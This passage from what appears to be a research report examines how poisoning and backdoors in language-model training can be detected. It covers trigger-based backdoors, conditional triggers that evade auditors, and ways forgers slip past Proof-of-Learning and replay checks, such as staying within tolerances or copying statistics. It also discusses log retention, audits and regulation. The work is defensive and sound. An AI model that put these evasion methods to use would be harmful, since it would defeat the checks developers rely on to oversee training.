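Even if the data looks clean, a team can test what the model has learned. Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit. In direct questioning, they asked the model about its favourite things and had GPT-5 judge whether something seemed wrong. In pre-fill audits, they wrote the start of a revealing answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish it. The third kind used Petri, a tool in which one AI model questions another and a third judges the conversation.

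Direct questioning raised an alarm in 100% of tests on models with the ordinary pro-Reagan preference, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. Because tampering is rare, most alarms from this test alone would be false. Petri's scores barely differed between poisoned and clean models, and the pre-fill results were mixed.

The testers in the successful test did not need to name Reagan, but it helped that they asked about favourites, because the poison affected those answers. The same questions might not reveal a hidden tendency to write insecure code.

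The researchers then made the preference conditional by training the model to favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Direct questioning and pre-fill audits did substantially worse on these models. A tester who asked about religion without mentioning Reagan, or about Reagan without asking for a religious preference, could easily miss the change.

A tester has to guess more when the behaviour is subtle. If a backdoor produces gibberish, finding the trigger is enough, because anyone can recognise the result. To find a subtle preference, the tester needs both a prompt that triggers it and a question that reveals it. With 1,000 plausible trigger topics and 1,000 plausible kinds of behaviour, there would be a million combinations to try.

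Testers have almost no chance of guessing an arbitrary trigger. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lowercase letters, and even a close guess may not work. In Souly and colleagues' German-switching experiment, phrases that resembled the trigger usually had no effect. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker could also require two triggers together, such as signs of an American codebase and a particular company's name. Internal tests would be unlikely to contain both.

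A developer has an advantage over an outside tester because it holds checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, which might reveal a change even without the trigger. They list this as a promising direction rather than a tested defence against their attack.

Old checkpoints become much more useful once somebody has found a backdoor's trigger. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor became effective only after the model had seen enough poisoned documents. Investigators could therefore try the trigger on each saved checkpoint to find roughly when the behaviour appeared. The poisoning must have started earlier, so they would need to search older training data as well as the data that came just before the change.

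## Re-running parts of training to check the record

Repeating the training steps between two checkpoints can reveal an edit that doesn't show up in the signed records or the loss. If somebody changed the weights in memory between those checkpoints, running the recorded code and data from the first will not reproduce the second. Re-execution is the most direct way to check that a run followed its record, but it doesn't test whether the recorded data and code were harmless.

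### Why segments work better than whole runs

Even if a team could afford to repeat a full run, the two models would probably differ without any tampering. Training starts from random weights, and different starting weights lead to different but equally good models. Reusing the original random seed reproduces the starting weights, but the chips also introduce differences.

Training software uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so a chip rounds the result of nearly every operation. This makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because 100.4 rounds down to 100 both times, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models split it differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a calculation that returns 0 on one type of NVIDIA GPU and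 0.0020 on another.

Each training step builds on the one before, so these differences grow. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. The weights still drifted further and further apart.

To repeat a segment of training, a checker needs the starting checkpoint with its optimizer state, the batches of data in their original order, the code and settings, and the state of the random number generator. The checker runs the same steps and measures how far the resulting weights are from the recorded ones. Unless the chips reproduce results exactly, the weights will drift from the recorded ones even if the original run was honest, though the drift is usually small over a few dozen steps. The checker therefore has to accept differences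 up to some tolerance. It should be larger than the differences between honest runs and smaller than the ones tampering causes, but the two ranges can overlap.

### Proof-of-Learning and the forgeries against it

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a protocol, mainly to settle disputes over stolen models, since only the real owner should have a log of the training. They also wanted to check the work of outside computers that do part of a training job. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the examples in each batch and signatures of the data. To save effort, the verifier re-runs only the intervals in which the weights changed most during each pass through the data, on the theory that a forged log would need unusually large jumps. They argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as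 training the model honestly.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) refuted the claim within the year in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, with a forgery that took less computation than honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that includes everyone behind the original protocol, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this forgery depended on lenient settings. They then produced forgeries that took less computation and worked across settings.

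Fang and colleagues mainly blame the tolerance, because nobody understands the noise in honest training well enough to set a tight one. Checking only the largest changes also let a forger influence which steps the verifier checked. The researchers conclude that nobody can prove such a protocol secure without a better theory of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robust and scalable versions of such protocols as an unsolved problem.

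These forgeries are less of a threat to a developer checking its own run. The forger in these papers already has a finished model and invents a history for it, whereas a saboteur inside a company changes part of a genuine run. If outside witnesses sign the log every hour, nobody can invent a history afterwards. But a saboteur could also hide a small change inside the tolerance or exploit a predictable choice of segments, so the checker should make the tolerance as small as possible and choose segments at random.

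### Making the replay exact

Srivastava and colleagues eliminate the tolerance by making the auditor's chips round the way the trainer's did. Both sides calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each intermediate result to 32 bits, which usually erases the differences between their chips' results. This fails when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as when 2.4999 and 2.5001 are rounded to 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded results near a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices. With this method, an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million came out identical on all three types of GPU.

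The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer couldn't predict which ones, so had to log far more. For the language model, the log was about 20 megabytes per step of 512 tokens, or 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, logging the 11.8 trillion tokens in *No Second Run* would take about 460 petabytes, and a larger model would produce more intermediate results per token.

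A developer can avoid this by repeating segments on the same kind of machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, where the same machine gives the same result every time, from reproducibility, where different hardware gives the same result down to the last bit. An internal check needs only determinism. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry, where it helps engineers diagnose unstable runs.

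Determinism slows training somewhat. *DASH* found that it reduced the throughput of one widely used program for attention (the operation that relates each token to others in the text) by up to 37.9%. Attention is only part of a training step, so the overall slowdown is smaller. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, which would add about 1.5 to 7.5 days to a 90-day run. The slowdown could be larger for models so big that several GPUs have to share each calculation, because deterministic communication between those GPUs currently has 64% to 89% less bandwidth.

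Full reproducibility takes more work. The company Gensyn trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, so that anyone can repeat any step on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and get exactly the same bits. The software adds numbers in a fixed order on every machine, which makes it somewhat slower, and calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. It also fixes the order of the training data regardless of how many GPUs are in use, which would have prevented the accidental reordering in *No Second Run*.

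Gensyn published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps and together cover the whole run. Until the whole run has been checked, the published hashes commit Gensyn to one record of the run but don't show that the record is true.

### SciCheck's two layers

*SciCheck* combines re-execution with statistical tests. One scientist submits a training run and another verifies it. The verifier trains a reference model with the same settings and records statistics about the gradients and weights after every batch. A detector learns what honest training looks like from these statistics, then examines the statistics submitted with the run. As a second layer, the verifier spot-checks the submitted run by re-executing ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each.

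The experiments covered 2,700 submitted runs of models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. In the dishonest runs, the scientist reversed the signs of some gradient entries, trained on corrupted examples, or stopped early and fabricated the rest of the record. Each attack affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the entries, examples or steps. The table gives the results of the 1,620 runs in the main experiment. The other 1,080 runs were controls in which the verifier trained the reference model differently.

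| Model | Task | F1 score | Honest runs rejected | Runs accepted with 10% of steps fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | Recognising signals in particle physics data | 0.966 | 0% | 38% |
| Convolutional network | Telling cats from dogs | 0.906 | 4.4% | 47% |
| Autoencoder | Reconstructing images of digits | 0.976 | 0% | 31% |

The F1 score combines the share of dishonest runs that the verifier rejected with the share of rejections that were correct. A perfect verifier scores 1, and one that rejected every run here would score 0.40. *SciCheck* rejected every run with reversed signs or corrupted examples. The only dishonest runs it missed were fabricated ones, and it caught every fabricated run in which half the steps were fake.

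The spot-check accounted for nearly all of the system's performance. On its own, it matched the full system on two of the models and scored slightly higher on the convolutional network (0.922), where the statistical layer wrongly rejected some honest runs.

The most useful statistic, the effective signal, measures how far the entries of a gradient point in the same direction. It is the square of their mean divided by the mean of their squares. If someone reverses the signs of a random share *s* of the entries, the squares don't change, but the mean *m* becomes on average

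(1 − *s*)*m* − *sm* = (1 − 2*s*)*m*.

The effective signal depends on the square of the mean, so reversing a fraction *s* of the signs reduces it to (1 − 2*s*)² of its value in an honest run. Reversing 10% of the signs leaves 64% of the signal, reversing 30% leaves 16%, and reversing half leaves none. The verifier rejected runs whose signal was below 40% of the reference run's, which in theory catches reversals of more than about 14% to 18%, depending on the model. In the experiments, this test caught every reversal of 30% or more. When 10% of the signs were reversed, it caught none of the reversals on two of the models and 29% of them on the third.

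The fabricated records passed because the dishonest scientist copied real statistics from the last genuine pass through the data and added a little noise. Given one fabricated and one honest run, the three detectors that *SciCheck* tested rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. An intruder who controls a run's logging software could similarly copy statistics from a clean run. Re-running a segment and recomputing its statistics would expose the copying, but only in that segment.

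Verification required 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources of retraining the model, mostly because the verifier had to train a full reference model. The spot-check took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but it relied on the reference run to set its tolerance. A team with deterministic training needs no tolerance, so it could skip the reference run.

The high scores are encouraging for detecting wholesale fraud, but the attacks were far larger than a backdoor needs to be. The mildest affected 10% of the entries, examples or steps, whereas poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for Souly and colleagues' largest models.

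### How many segments to check

If a share *s* of a run's segments doesn't match the record and a team checks *k* segments at random, each check misses with probability 1 − *s*. The chance of catching at least one altered segment is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

| Share of segments altered | 10 checks | 100 checks | 459 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
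| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of the run that was altered, not on the run's length, so a few hundred are enough to catch anyone who faked 1% of even a very long run. But to have a 99% chance of finding a single altered segment among 10,000, the team would have to check 9,900 of them, which means repeating almost the whole run. Cutting the run into longer or shorter segments doesn't help, because the chance of catching one altered step equals the share of training that the team repeats.

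The chance of catching tampering therefore depends heavily on how many segments it affects. Suppose somebody trains a model on 250 poisoned documents that don't appear in the record. If each document is in a different segment, out of 10,000 segments in total, then 2.5% of the segments are altered and 100 checks have a 92% chance of finding at least one. The chance is only 1% if all the documents are in the same segment.

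The formula also holds only if every altered segment fails its check. One extra document in a large batch changes the weights very little, so a check with a loose tolerance could miss it. If a check detects an altered segment only with probability *d*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *sd*)^*k*. With 1% of segments altered and *d* = 0.5, 100 checks detect at least one altered segment 39% of the time instead of 63%.

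*SciCheck* reports a forged run that passed the check. The forger stopped training after 35 of the 50 steps in a segment. The measured error was 0.58, where 1 would mean that the recorded weights hadn't moved at all. This was within the model's tolerance of 0.65, which was needed because its calculations weren't exactly repeatable.

The attacker also mustn't know which segments the team will check. If the team draws ten segments and reveals them as training proceeds, an attacker who has seen all ten knows the rest of the run is safe to alter. *SciCheck* suggests giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so earlier draws reveal nothing about later ones. The team should also confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends with the released model. Otherwise, someone could supply genuine segments from one run and the final weights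 from another.

Teams can also re-run segments where something odd happened, such as a loss spike or an unexplained restart. They should still keep the random checks, because an insider will know which events attract attention.

Lighter checks at every step could catch some of the edits that sampling misses. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that multiplies the weights by fixed random matrices before and after each update and records hashes of the much smaller results in a signed log. If somebody edits a few weights in memory between two updates, the hash recorded after the first won't match the one recorded before the second, so the edit can be detected from the log without re-running any training. An attacker can avoid the mismatch by making the change during an update, so the system also replays randomly chosen updates.

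Liu and Sharma tested this method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and it increased training time by at most 19%, which would add about 17 days to a 90-day run. The fast version depends on a scrambled program on the trainer's own machine, and they assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. An intruder with administrator rights and plenty of time might be able to do either.

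### Poisoned data replays perfectly

Many kinds of tampering pass this check because the record describes them accurately. One example is the approved edit that raised forum posts to 2% of the training data. A checker who repeats the segment will also train on 2% forum posts and get exactly the recorded weights. If the posts contain poison, the model will learn from it in the repeated segment too.

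*SciCheck* caught its corrupted examples only because the verifier repeated the segments with the correct data. If the approved dataset had already contained the corruption, the weights would have matched.

The same goes for code. A checker who uses the run's own container image will run any malicious code inside it and reproduce the result. Rebuilding the image independently would expose a change made on the build server, but not a malicious package or a harmful line that reviewers approved.

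*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting data and code designed to deceive partial re-execution as an open research problem. Re-execution still helps investigators who suspect poisoning, because they can confirm that the recorded data is what the model was trained on in the segments they repeated. If training is deterministic, they can also repeat a segment without the suspicious documents and measure what changes, although the effect of a few documents in one segment may be too small to interpret.

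### Checking a frontier run

If a 90-day run is divided into 10,000 segments, each covers about 13 minutes. Repeating 459 of them would take 4.6% of the run's computing, or about four days on the whole cluster. If deterministic training adds another 1.6% to 8.2%, the total is 6% to 13% of the cost of the run. That is expensive, but far less so than repeating the whole run.

Each check also needs a full copy of the starting state, which takes up about 14 terabytes for a model with 1 trillion parameters. Saving all 10,000 copies would take 140 petabytes. *SciCheck* saves space by drawing the segments to check after each pass through the data and deleting the checkpoints for the rest, but a large language model may see most of its data only once. A developer could instead draw segments at the end of each day, which would require about 1.6 petabytes for the day's checkpoints, plus room for the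 selected ones until somebody has checked them.

The checker also needs a lot of hardware. Holding 14 terabytes in GPU memory takes at least 175 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and on most systems the checker has to divide the work among GPUs exactly as the original run did to get identical results. Volunteers with single machines can audit OPEN-1B, but not a model of this size.

Some mismatches will have innocent causes. At the rate reported in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would have about 18 incidents of silent data corruption in 90 days. If each incident affected one segment, 459 random checks would find about one on average. The team would have to rerun any mismatched segment on other machines, then work out whether a faulty chip or a person had changed the original.

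Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates its own training material. The software that produces its answers usually differs from the software that updates its weights, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) makes these probabilities identical, even when the two programs divide the model among different numbers of GPUs. Tool use adds further variation because a website or test program may respond differently the second time. A team could save the answers and rewards and reuse them as fixed data, but it would then have to check separately that the model produced those answers and that the grader worked properly.

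*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to enforce rules on large training runs. Firmware on the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, and inspectors would verify that the training the developer reports produces those weights. The same snapshots could help a company investigate its own staff, because an engineer who can edit the training code would not normally control the firmware. Baker and colleagues add that the two sides would probably need separate, physically secured clusters to re-run the training, and nobody has built these yet.

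### Zero-knowledge proofs

To re-run part of training, a checker needs the weights, data and code, which few developers would share with an outsider. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs.

Computing time has been the main obstacle. Srivastava and colleagues compare their method with a 2024 proof system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. Their method took six seconds. At 22 minutes each, proving 100,000 steps of that tiny model would take more than four years. Earlier systems also replace floating-point numbers with a simpler kind, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed.

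Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design in June 2026 that they think could work for frontier models. The developer first publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During the run, the GPUs hash their intermediate results, while separate devices record hashes of the traffic between machines. An auditor then picks a step, and the developer repeats it and proves that a random sample of its numbers is correct.

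Proving only a sample of the numbers makes the system practical, but the auditor can again miss small changes. With 4,605 sampled numbers, the auditor is almost certain to notice a change that affects 1% of the numbers in a result, but has about a 0.5% chance of noticing one that affects one number in a million.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly for determinism, and that a deployable prototype would take three years. The riskiest of the 13 open problems they list is proving that backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients, was computed correctly for a model with at least a million parameters. They say nobody has done this. They presumably mean with the GPUs' own arithmetic, since they also cite proofs that use simpler numbers for models with tens of millions of parameters. The design doesn't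 yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and include some of the largest models.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. It describes real-time proofs that a company is running a particular finished model as increasingly plausible for frontier models in the coming years, but lists assurance of training as a direction for future research.

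A developer investigating its own run doesn't need to hide the weights from itself, so it can repeat the segment. Secrecy also limits what an outside auditor can learn. A valid proof could confirm that the run used 2% forum posts from the committed dataset, but the auditor wouldn't be able to read any of the posts.

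## How long records are kept and what an audit can conclude

An auditor can re-run part of a training run only if somebody saved the checkpoint, data and code at the time. To find out who changed them, the auditor also needs logs, which many companies delete long before anyone notices a careful intruder.

Intruders can go undetected for longer than an organisation keeps its logs. Suspected Chinese spies installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM at American law firms, software providers and other companies. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that they went undetected for 393 days on average. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* says many organisations keep logs for only 90 days to save money. If such an organisation discovered an intrusion after 393 days, it would have no logs from the first 303, including the day the intruders got in. If it kept logs for 360 days, it would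 still be missing the first 33.

The intruders also preferred machines that record little, such as network appliances that can't run an endpoint agent. In one case that Yoder and colleagues document, the intruders copied a server that held login credentials and deleted the copy 28 minutes later. They never switched the copy on, so the security tools installed on it never ran. The management server logged the copying, but once that log expired there might have been no trace that the copy had been made.

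In several cases, investigators found the backdoor only in old backup images because someone had removed it before they arrived. Saved checkpoints and container images from a training run could likewise preserve evidence of a change after the logs are gone.

Some kinds of log also expire sooner than others. Mandiant reports that endpoint security products often keep alerts for 180 days or more, but keep the detailed events behind them for only 7 to 30 days. An investigator who examines an alert two months later may be unable to tell what caused it.

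Attackers destroy some logs before they would expire. One suspected state-sponsored group deleted login records and audit entries from the machines it used, and a ransomware attack encrypted a victim's network logs along with its servers. Mandiant recommends sending copies of logs to central storage and raising an alert if a machine unexpectedly stops sending them. Sophos (2026) says its investigators are often missing some of the logs for the systems involved, and sometimes all of them, so in many cases they can say only that the attacker used someone's credentials.

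### A retention rule for a training run

Tampering with a model may come to light long after training ends, so a developer needs to keep logs for longer than the run lasts. Suppose an intruder is already inside when the run begins and tampers on the first day, and somebody discovers the change on the model's last day in service. To see how the intruder got in, an investigator would need logs going back

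*R* = *D* + *T* + *S*

days, where *D* is how long the intruder was inside before the run, *T* is the length of the run, and *S* is the model's time in service, counted from its first internal use. Nobody knows *D* in advance, but the expected dwell time is a reasonable allowance for it.

For a 90-day run and a year in service, *R* is 577 days using Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage cases, or 848 days using the BRICKSTORM average. Some intruders will have been inside for longer than that median or average, so a cautious developer would add a margin. If the developer kept logs for only 90 days, the last log of the run would expire about nine months before the model left service.

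A model's time in service is also hard to predict, so a developer would do better to tie deletion to an event than to a number of days. It could keep the records until it has retired that model and every later model trained on its output. If it has published the weights, other people can keep using the model indefinitely, so there is no obvious date for deleting the records. The developer should also stop deleting records as soon as anyone suspects tampering, because an investigation can take weeks.

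Keeping every event for 848 days would be expensive. Mandiant suggests copying a filtered set to long-term storage, starting with logins, program launches, access to sensitive resources and changes in privileges. For a training run, the set should also include job launches and every write to the storage that holds datasets and checkpoints. If 1,000 machines each produced a gigabyte of filtered logs a day, the logs would fill 848 terabytes after 848 days. That is the size of about 60 full checkpoints of a model with 1 trillion parameters, and a developer of such a model could afford to store it. Hashes, approvals and final job settings take up so little space that there is no good reason to delete them.

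### Three findings an investigator can give

Investigators who examine the surviving records can reach three quite different conclusions.

| Finding | What it establishes | Records it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering found | Somebody made an unauthorised change that affected the run | The approved version, the version the run used and the record of approvals, plus login and storage logs to show who made the change |
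| No evidence of tampering | A particular search found nothing | A list of the records searched, the dates they cover and the methods used |
| Named artefacts not altered | These files are the same as when somebody recorded their hashes | The files, and earlier hashes that the attacker could not change |

Companies usually report that they found no evidence of tampering, which readers can easily mistake for proof that nothing changed. F5, which makes networking software, learned in August 2025 that intruders had broken in. In *Lessons we are learning from our security incident*, F5 says it has no evidence that anyone modified its source code or its build and release pipelines, and that two security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, validated this assessment. CyberScoop reports that NCC Group had "thus far" found no malicious code or backdoors in its review of the source code.

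Examining code gives stronger evidence than searching logs, but reviewers can miss a well-hidden backdoor. The Stack (2025) points out that F5 did not say when the breach began, so customers could not tell whether the search covered the whole intrusion. Hugging Face reached a firmer conclusion about its container images and packages in July 2026 because it compared their hashes with the expected values.

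The value of finding no evidence depends on how likely the search was to find tampering if it had occurred. If investigators start with a probability *p* that somebody tampered, and their search would detect tampering with probability *d*, then the probability after an unsuccessful search is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose *p* is 10% and the search catches 90% of any tampering that the records cover. If the records are complete, finding nothing lowers the probability of tampering to about 1%. But if the intruder was inside for 393 days and was equally likely to tamper on any of them, and the logs cover only the last 90, then *d* is about 21%. Finding nothing then lowers the probability only from 10% to about 8%.

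### An altered dataset discovered after release

Suppose somebody replaces 250 documents in a stored dataset on day 30 of a 90-day run. The developer uses the model internally for six weeks and then releases it. Nine months later, about 372 days after the replacement, a customer reports strange behaviour.

A developer with good records can establish what happened to the data because it has a signed manifest of the approved dataset and a write-once copy of the text the run used. Investigators hash each document in the copy, find 250 that don't match the manifest, and look for an approved change that would explain them. If there is none, they can report tampering. To identify who did it, they also need the storage and login records from day 30. A company that keeps those records for one year would have deleted them about a week before the customer complained.

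If the developer has the manifest and only the current copy of the dataset, a mismatch shows that the data changed, but the change could have happened after training. The developer may still be able to determine which text the run used by repeating a segment of training that included some of the 250 documents, once with the approved text and once with the altered text. If training was deterministic, only the version that the run used will reproduce the recorded weights. This requires the original batch order and saved checkpoints from both ends of the segment.

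Without a manifest or a checkpoint, investigators can only search the logs that remain. They may correctly report finding no evidence of tampering, but that would mean little because the logs for day 30 no longer exist. The customer's report would be better evidence than the search.

Hashes would also help with the run's other datasets. If their hashes match the manifest, investigators can report that those datasets have not changed since the developer made the manifest, and concentrate on the one that has. But a match can't rule out poisoned data that was already there when the developer computed the hashes.

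### Internal audit

An engineer who investigates a run may be investigating close colleagues or a manager. Internal auditors, who are standard in banks and listed companies, should be more independent because they check a company's controls and report directly to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that reviews of AI companies extend beyond particular technical claims to the organisation's overall controls.

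Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model's behaviour, of the systems around it (such as access controls and logging), and of how the company makes decisions. For tampering, the systems audit matters most because it can test whether the records would support an investigation. For example, auditors could make a harmless change to a dataset, wait three months and ask the security team to trace it. Gomez and colleagues expect systems to change more slowly than models, so the results of a systems audit should stay valid for longer. They also think ordinary IT auditors have many of the necessary skills.

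However, annual audits would probably be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, and a 90-day run could start and finish between two annual audits. They discuss quarterly, ad hoc and continuous audits as alternatives, but warn that frequent audits take time from developers and safety staff.

Internal auditors need access to logs, code and infrastructure, so an intruder who took over an auditor's account could learn what the company records and what it misses. Gomez and colleagues suggest tiered access, time limits and isolated rooms for the most sensitive material. The company could also make auditors' accounts read-only, so that an intruder couldn't use a stolen one to alter the evidence. It can combine an in-house chief auditor, who sees the most sensitive records, with outside specialists who see only what they need.

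### Outside audit and its four levels

Internal auditors still depend on the company for their jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) considers them not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on their own. It proposes audits by third parties with access to non-public information, at four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table lists the access most relevant to a training run. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

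| Level | Duration | Access most relevant to training | Estimated cost | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of the model through an API, and the company's written statements about training | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, records of computing use, past incidents and staff interviews | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
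| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuous | All models including their weights, detailed logs with cryptographic provenance, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Training data, weights, tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

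Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word, so a clean result would provide almost no evidence against tampering. At AAL-2, auditors can expose careless security and check whether staff follow the stated policies, but they assume that the areas they sample represent the rest. If one of 100,000 changes to a run were malicious, auditors who examined a random 1% of the changes would have a 1% chance of looking at it.

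The levels mainly measure how well an audit could withstand deception by the company. But someone who tampers with a run usually deceives the company too. Its managers could hand over every record they have, and the auditors would still reach the wrong conclusion if those records were false. An AAL-2 audit would therefore offer limited protection against a skilled insider, even at an honest company.

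An audit could also miss tampering that no specialist is assigned to look for. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to check that no gap remains between conventional security testing and AI-specific threats such as data poisoning. Otherwise, the penetration testers might examine the cluster and the AI evaluators might test the finished model, while nobody checks the training data.

Audit conclusions go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to list the conditions it depends on and to expire if those conditions change materially. There is no agreement yet on which changes are material. Training software changes every day, so a strict rule would constantly invalidate the audit, but a loose one could let a malicious update through without a new review.

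### Objections to outside audit

Companies may object that auditors could leak their secrets or become a route for sabotage. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and penetration testers under strict terms. They suggest that AI auditors work on the company's premises, that different auditors see different parts, and that secure environments let them run tests without taking data away. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested one such environment, though only on small, non-production models.

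Such methods should work well for checking hashes, but they work less well when auditors suspect poisoned data, because then someone has to examine the training examples.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers than for smaller ones, because even several million dollars a year is small compared with what the largest spend on training. Brundage and colleagues would reserve the expensive levels for the most serious risks and expect automation to lower some costs. The shortage of skilled people may be a harder constraint than money.

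The most serious weakness of audits for detecting tampering is that auditors depend on records the company supplies. An auditor can check that a log is internally consistent and still not know what the log leaves out. The company can also limit the scope of the audit, as OpenAI did when it asked METR and Redwood Research to review only the events of 7 to 13 July 2026.

Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies, including sampling logs at random, rewarding whistleblowers, and compute accounting, which compares a company's computing power with the work it has declared. They also think auditors should, like financial auditors, draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

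Compute accounting could expose a secret training run, but tampering inside a declared run may use no extra compute. The engineer who raised the share of forum posts from 0.4% to 2%, for example, would leave the total compute unchanged. Whistleblowers can't help if the person responsible acted alone. In such cases, auditors need evidence that doesn't depend on the company's honesty or competence, such as log fingerprints that outside witnesses signed during the run, and the results of re-running training segments that the auditors choose.

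Auditors who rely on a company for future work may also hesitate to criticise it, even if their current fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting how much of an auditor's revenue comes from one client, and want research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company they audit.

### What the law and standards require

A 2021 White House memorandum, M-21-31, required US federal agencies to keep logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cheaper "cold" storage, according to Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*. The White House budget office (OMB) rescinded it on 22 May 2026. Its replacement, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. It argues that keeping vast quantities of data without a clear use was neither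 feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

The old period of 30 months, or about 913 days, would have covered both the average BRICKSTORM intrusion and the 848 days in the training example. An agency that kept logs only for the new minimum would lose the records of the first 28 days of that average intrusion, including the entry. The memorandum is also inconsistent about searchable logs. It sets a minimum of six months, but the "Advanced" level that agencies must eventually reach requires only three.

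In other respects, the new rules would suit a training cluster quite well. They require accurate timestamps and logs that identify which data somebody accessed, modified or destroyed. CISA published more detailed guidance in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, the guidance distinguishes between logs that must be searchable at once, logs that can go into cheaper storage and logs that nobody should be able to alter. It also treats the logging system as a target, because an attacker who controls it could keep defenders from seeing an attack or corrupt the evidence.

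OMB's rules apply to systems run by an agency or on its behalf, with exceptions for national security systems. They would cover a training cluster run this way, but not one that a company runs for its own commercial models. CISA encourages other government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to use its guidance as a benchmark, but they don't have to.

SP 800-218A, published in 2024 by the US standards agency NIST, covers training more directly. It extends NIST's secure software development practices to training data, model weights and the environments where developers build models. But it is voluntary, so developers can decide how much of it to follow.

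The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Those logs cover the system in use, so they would not show who altered a dataset during training. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. That duty can cover a training cluster, but the Act sets no retention period for it.

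Many frontier developers have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Gomez and colleagues explain that its eighth commitment requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether their processes for managing systemic risk are adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The assessment can cover risks during training, but companies decide whether internal or outside auditors do it.

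California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. The requirement covers weights on a training cluster as well as those awaiting release. But a company could describe its protections fully and still delete its access logs after 90 days.
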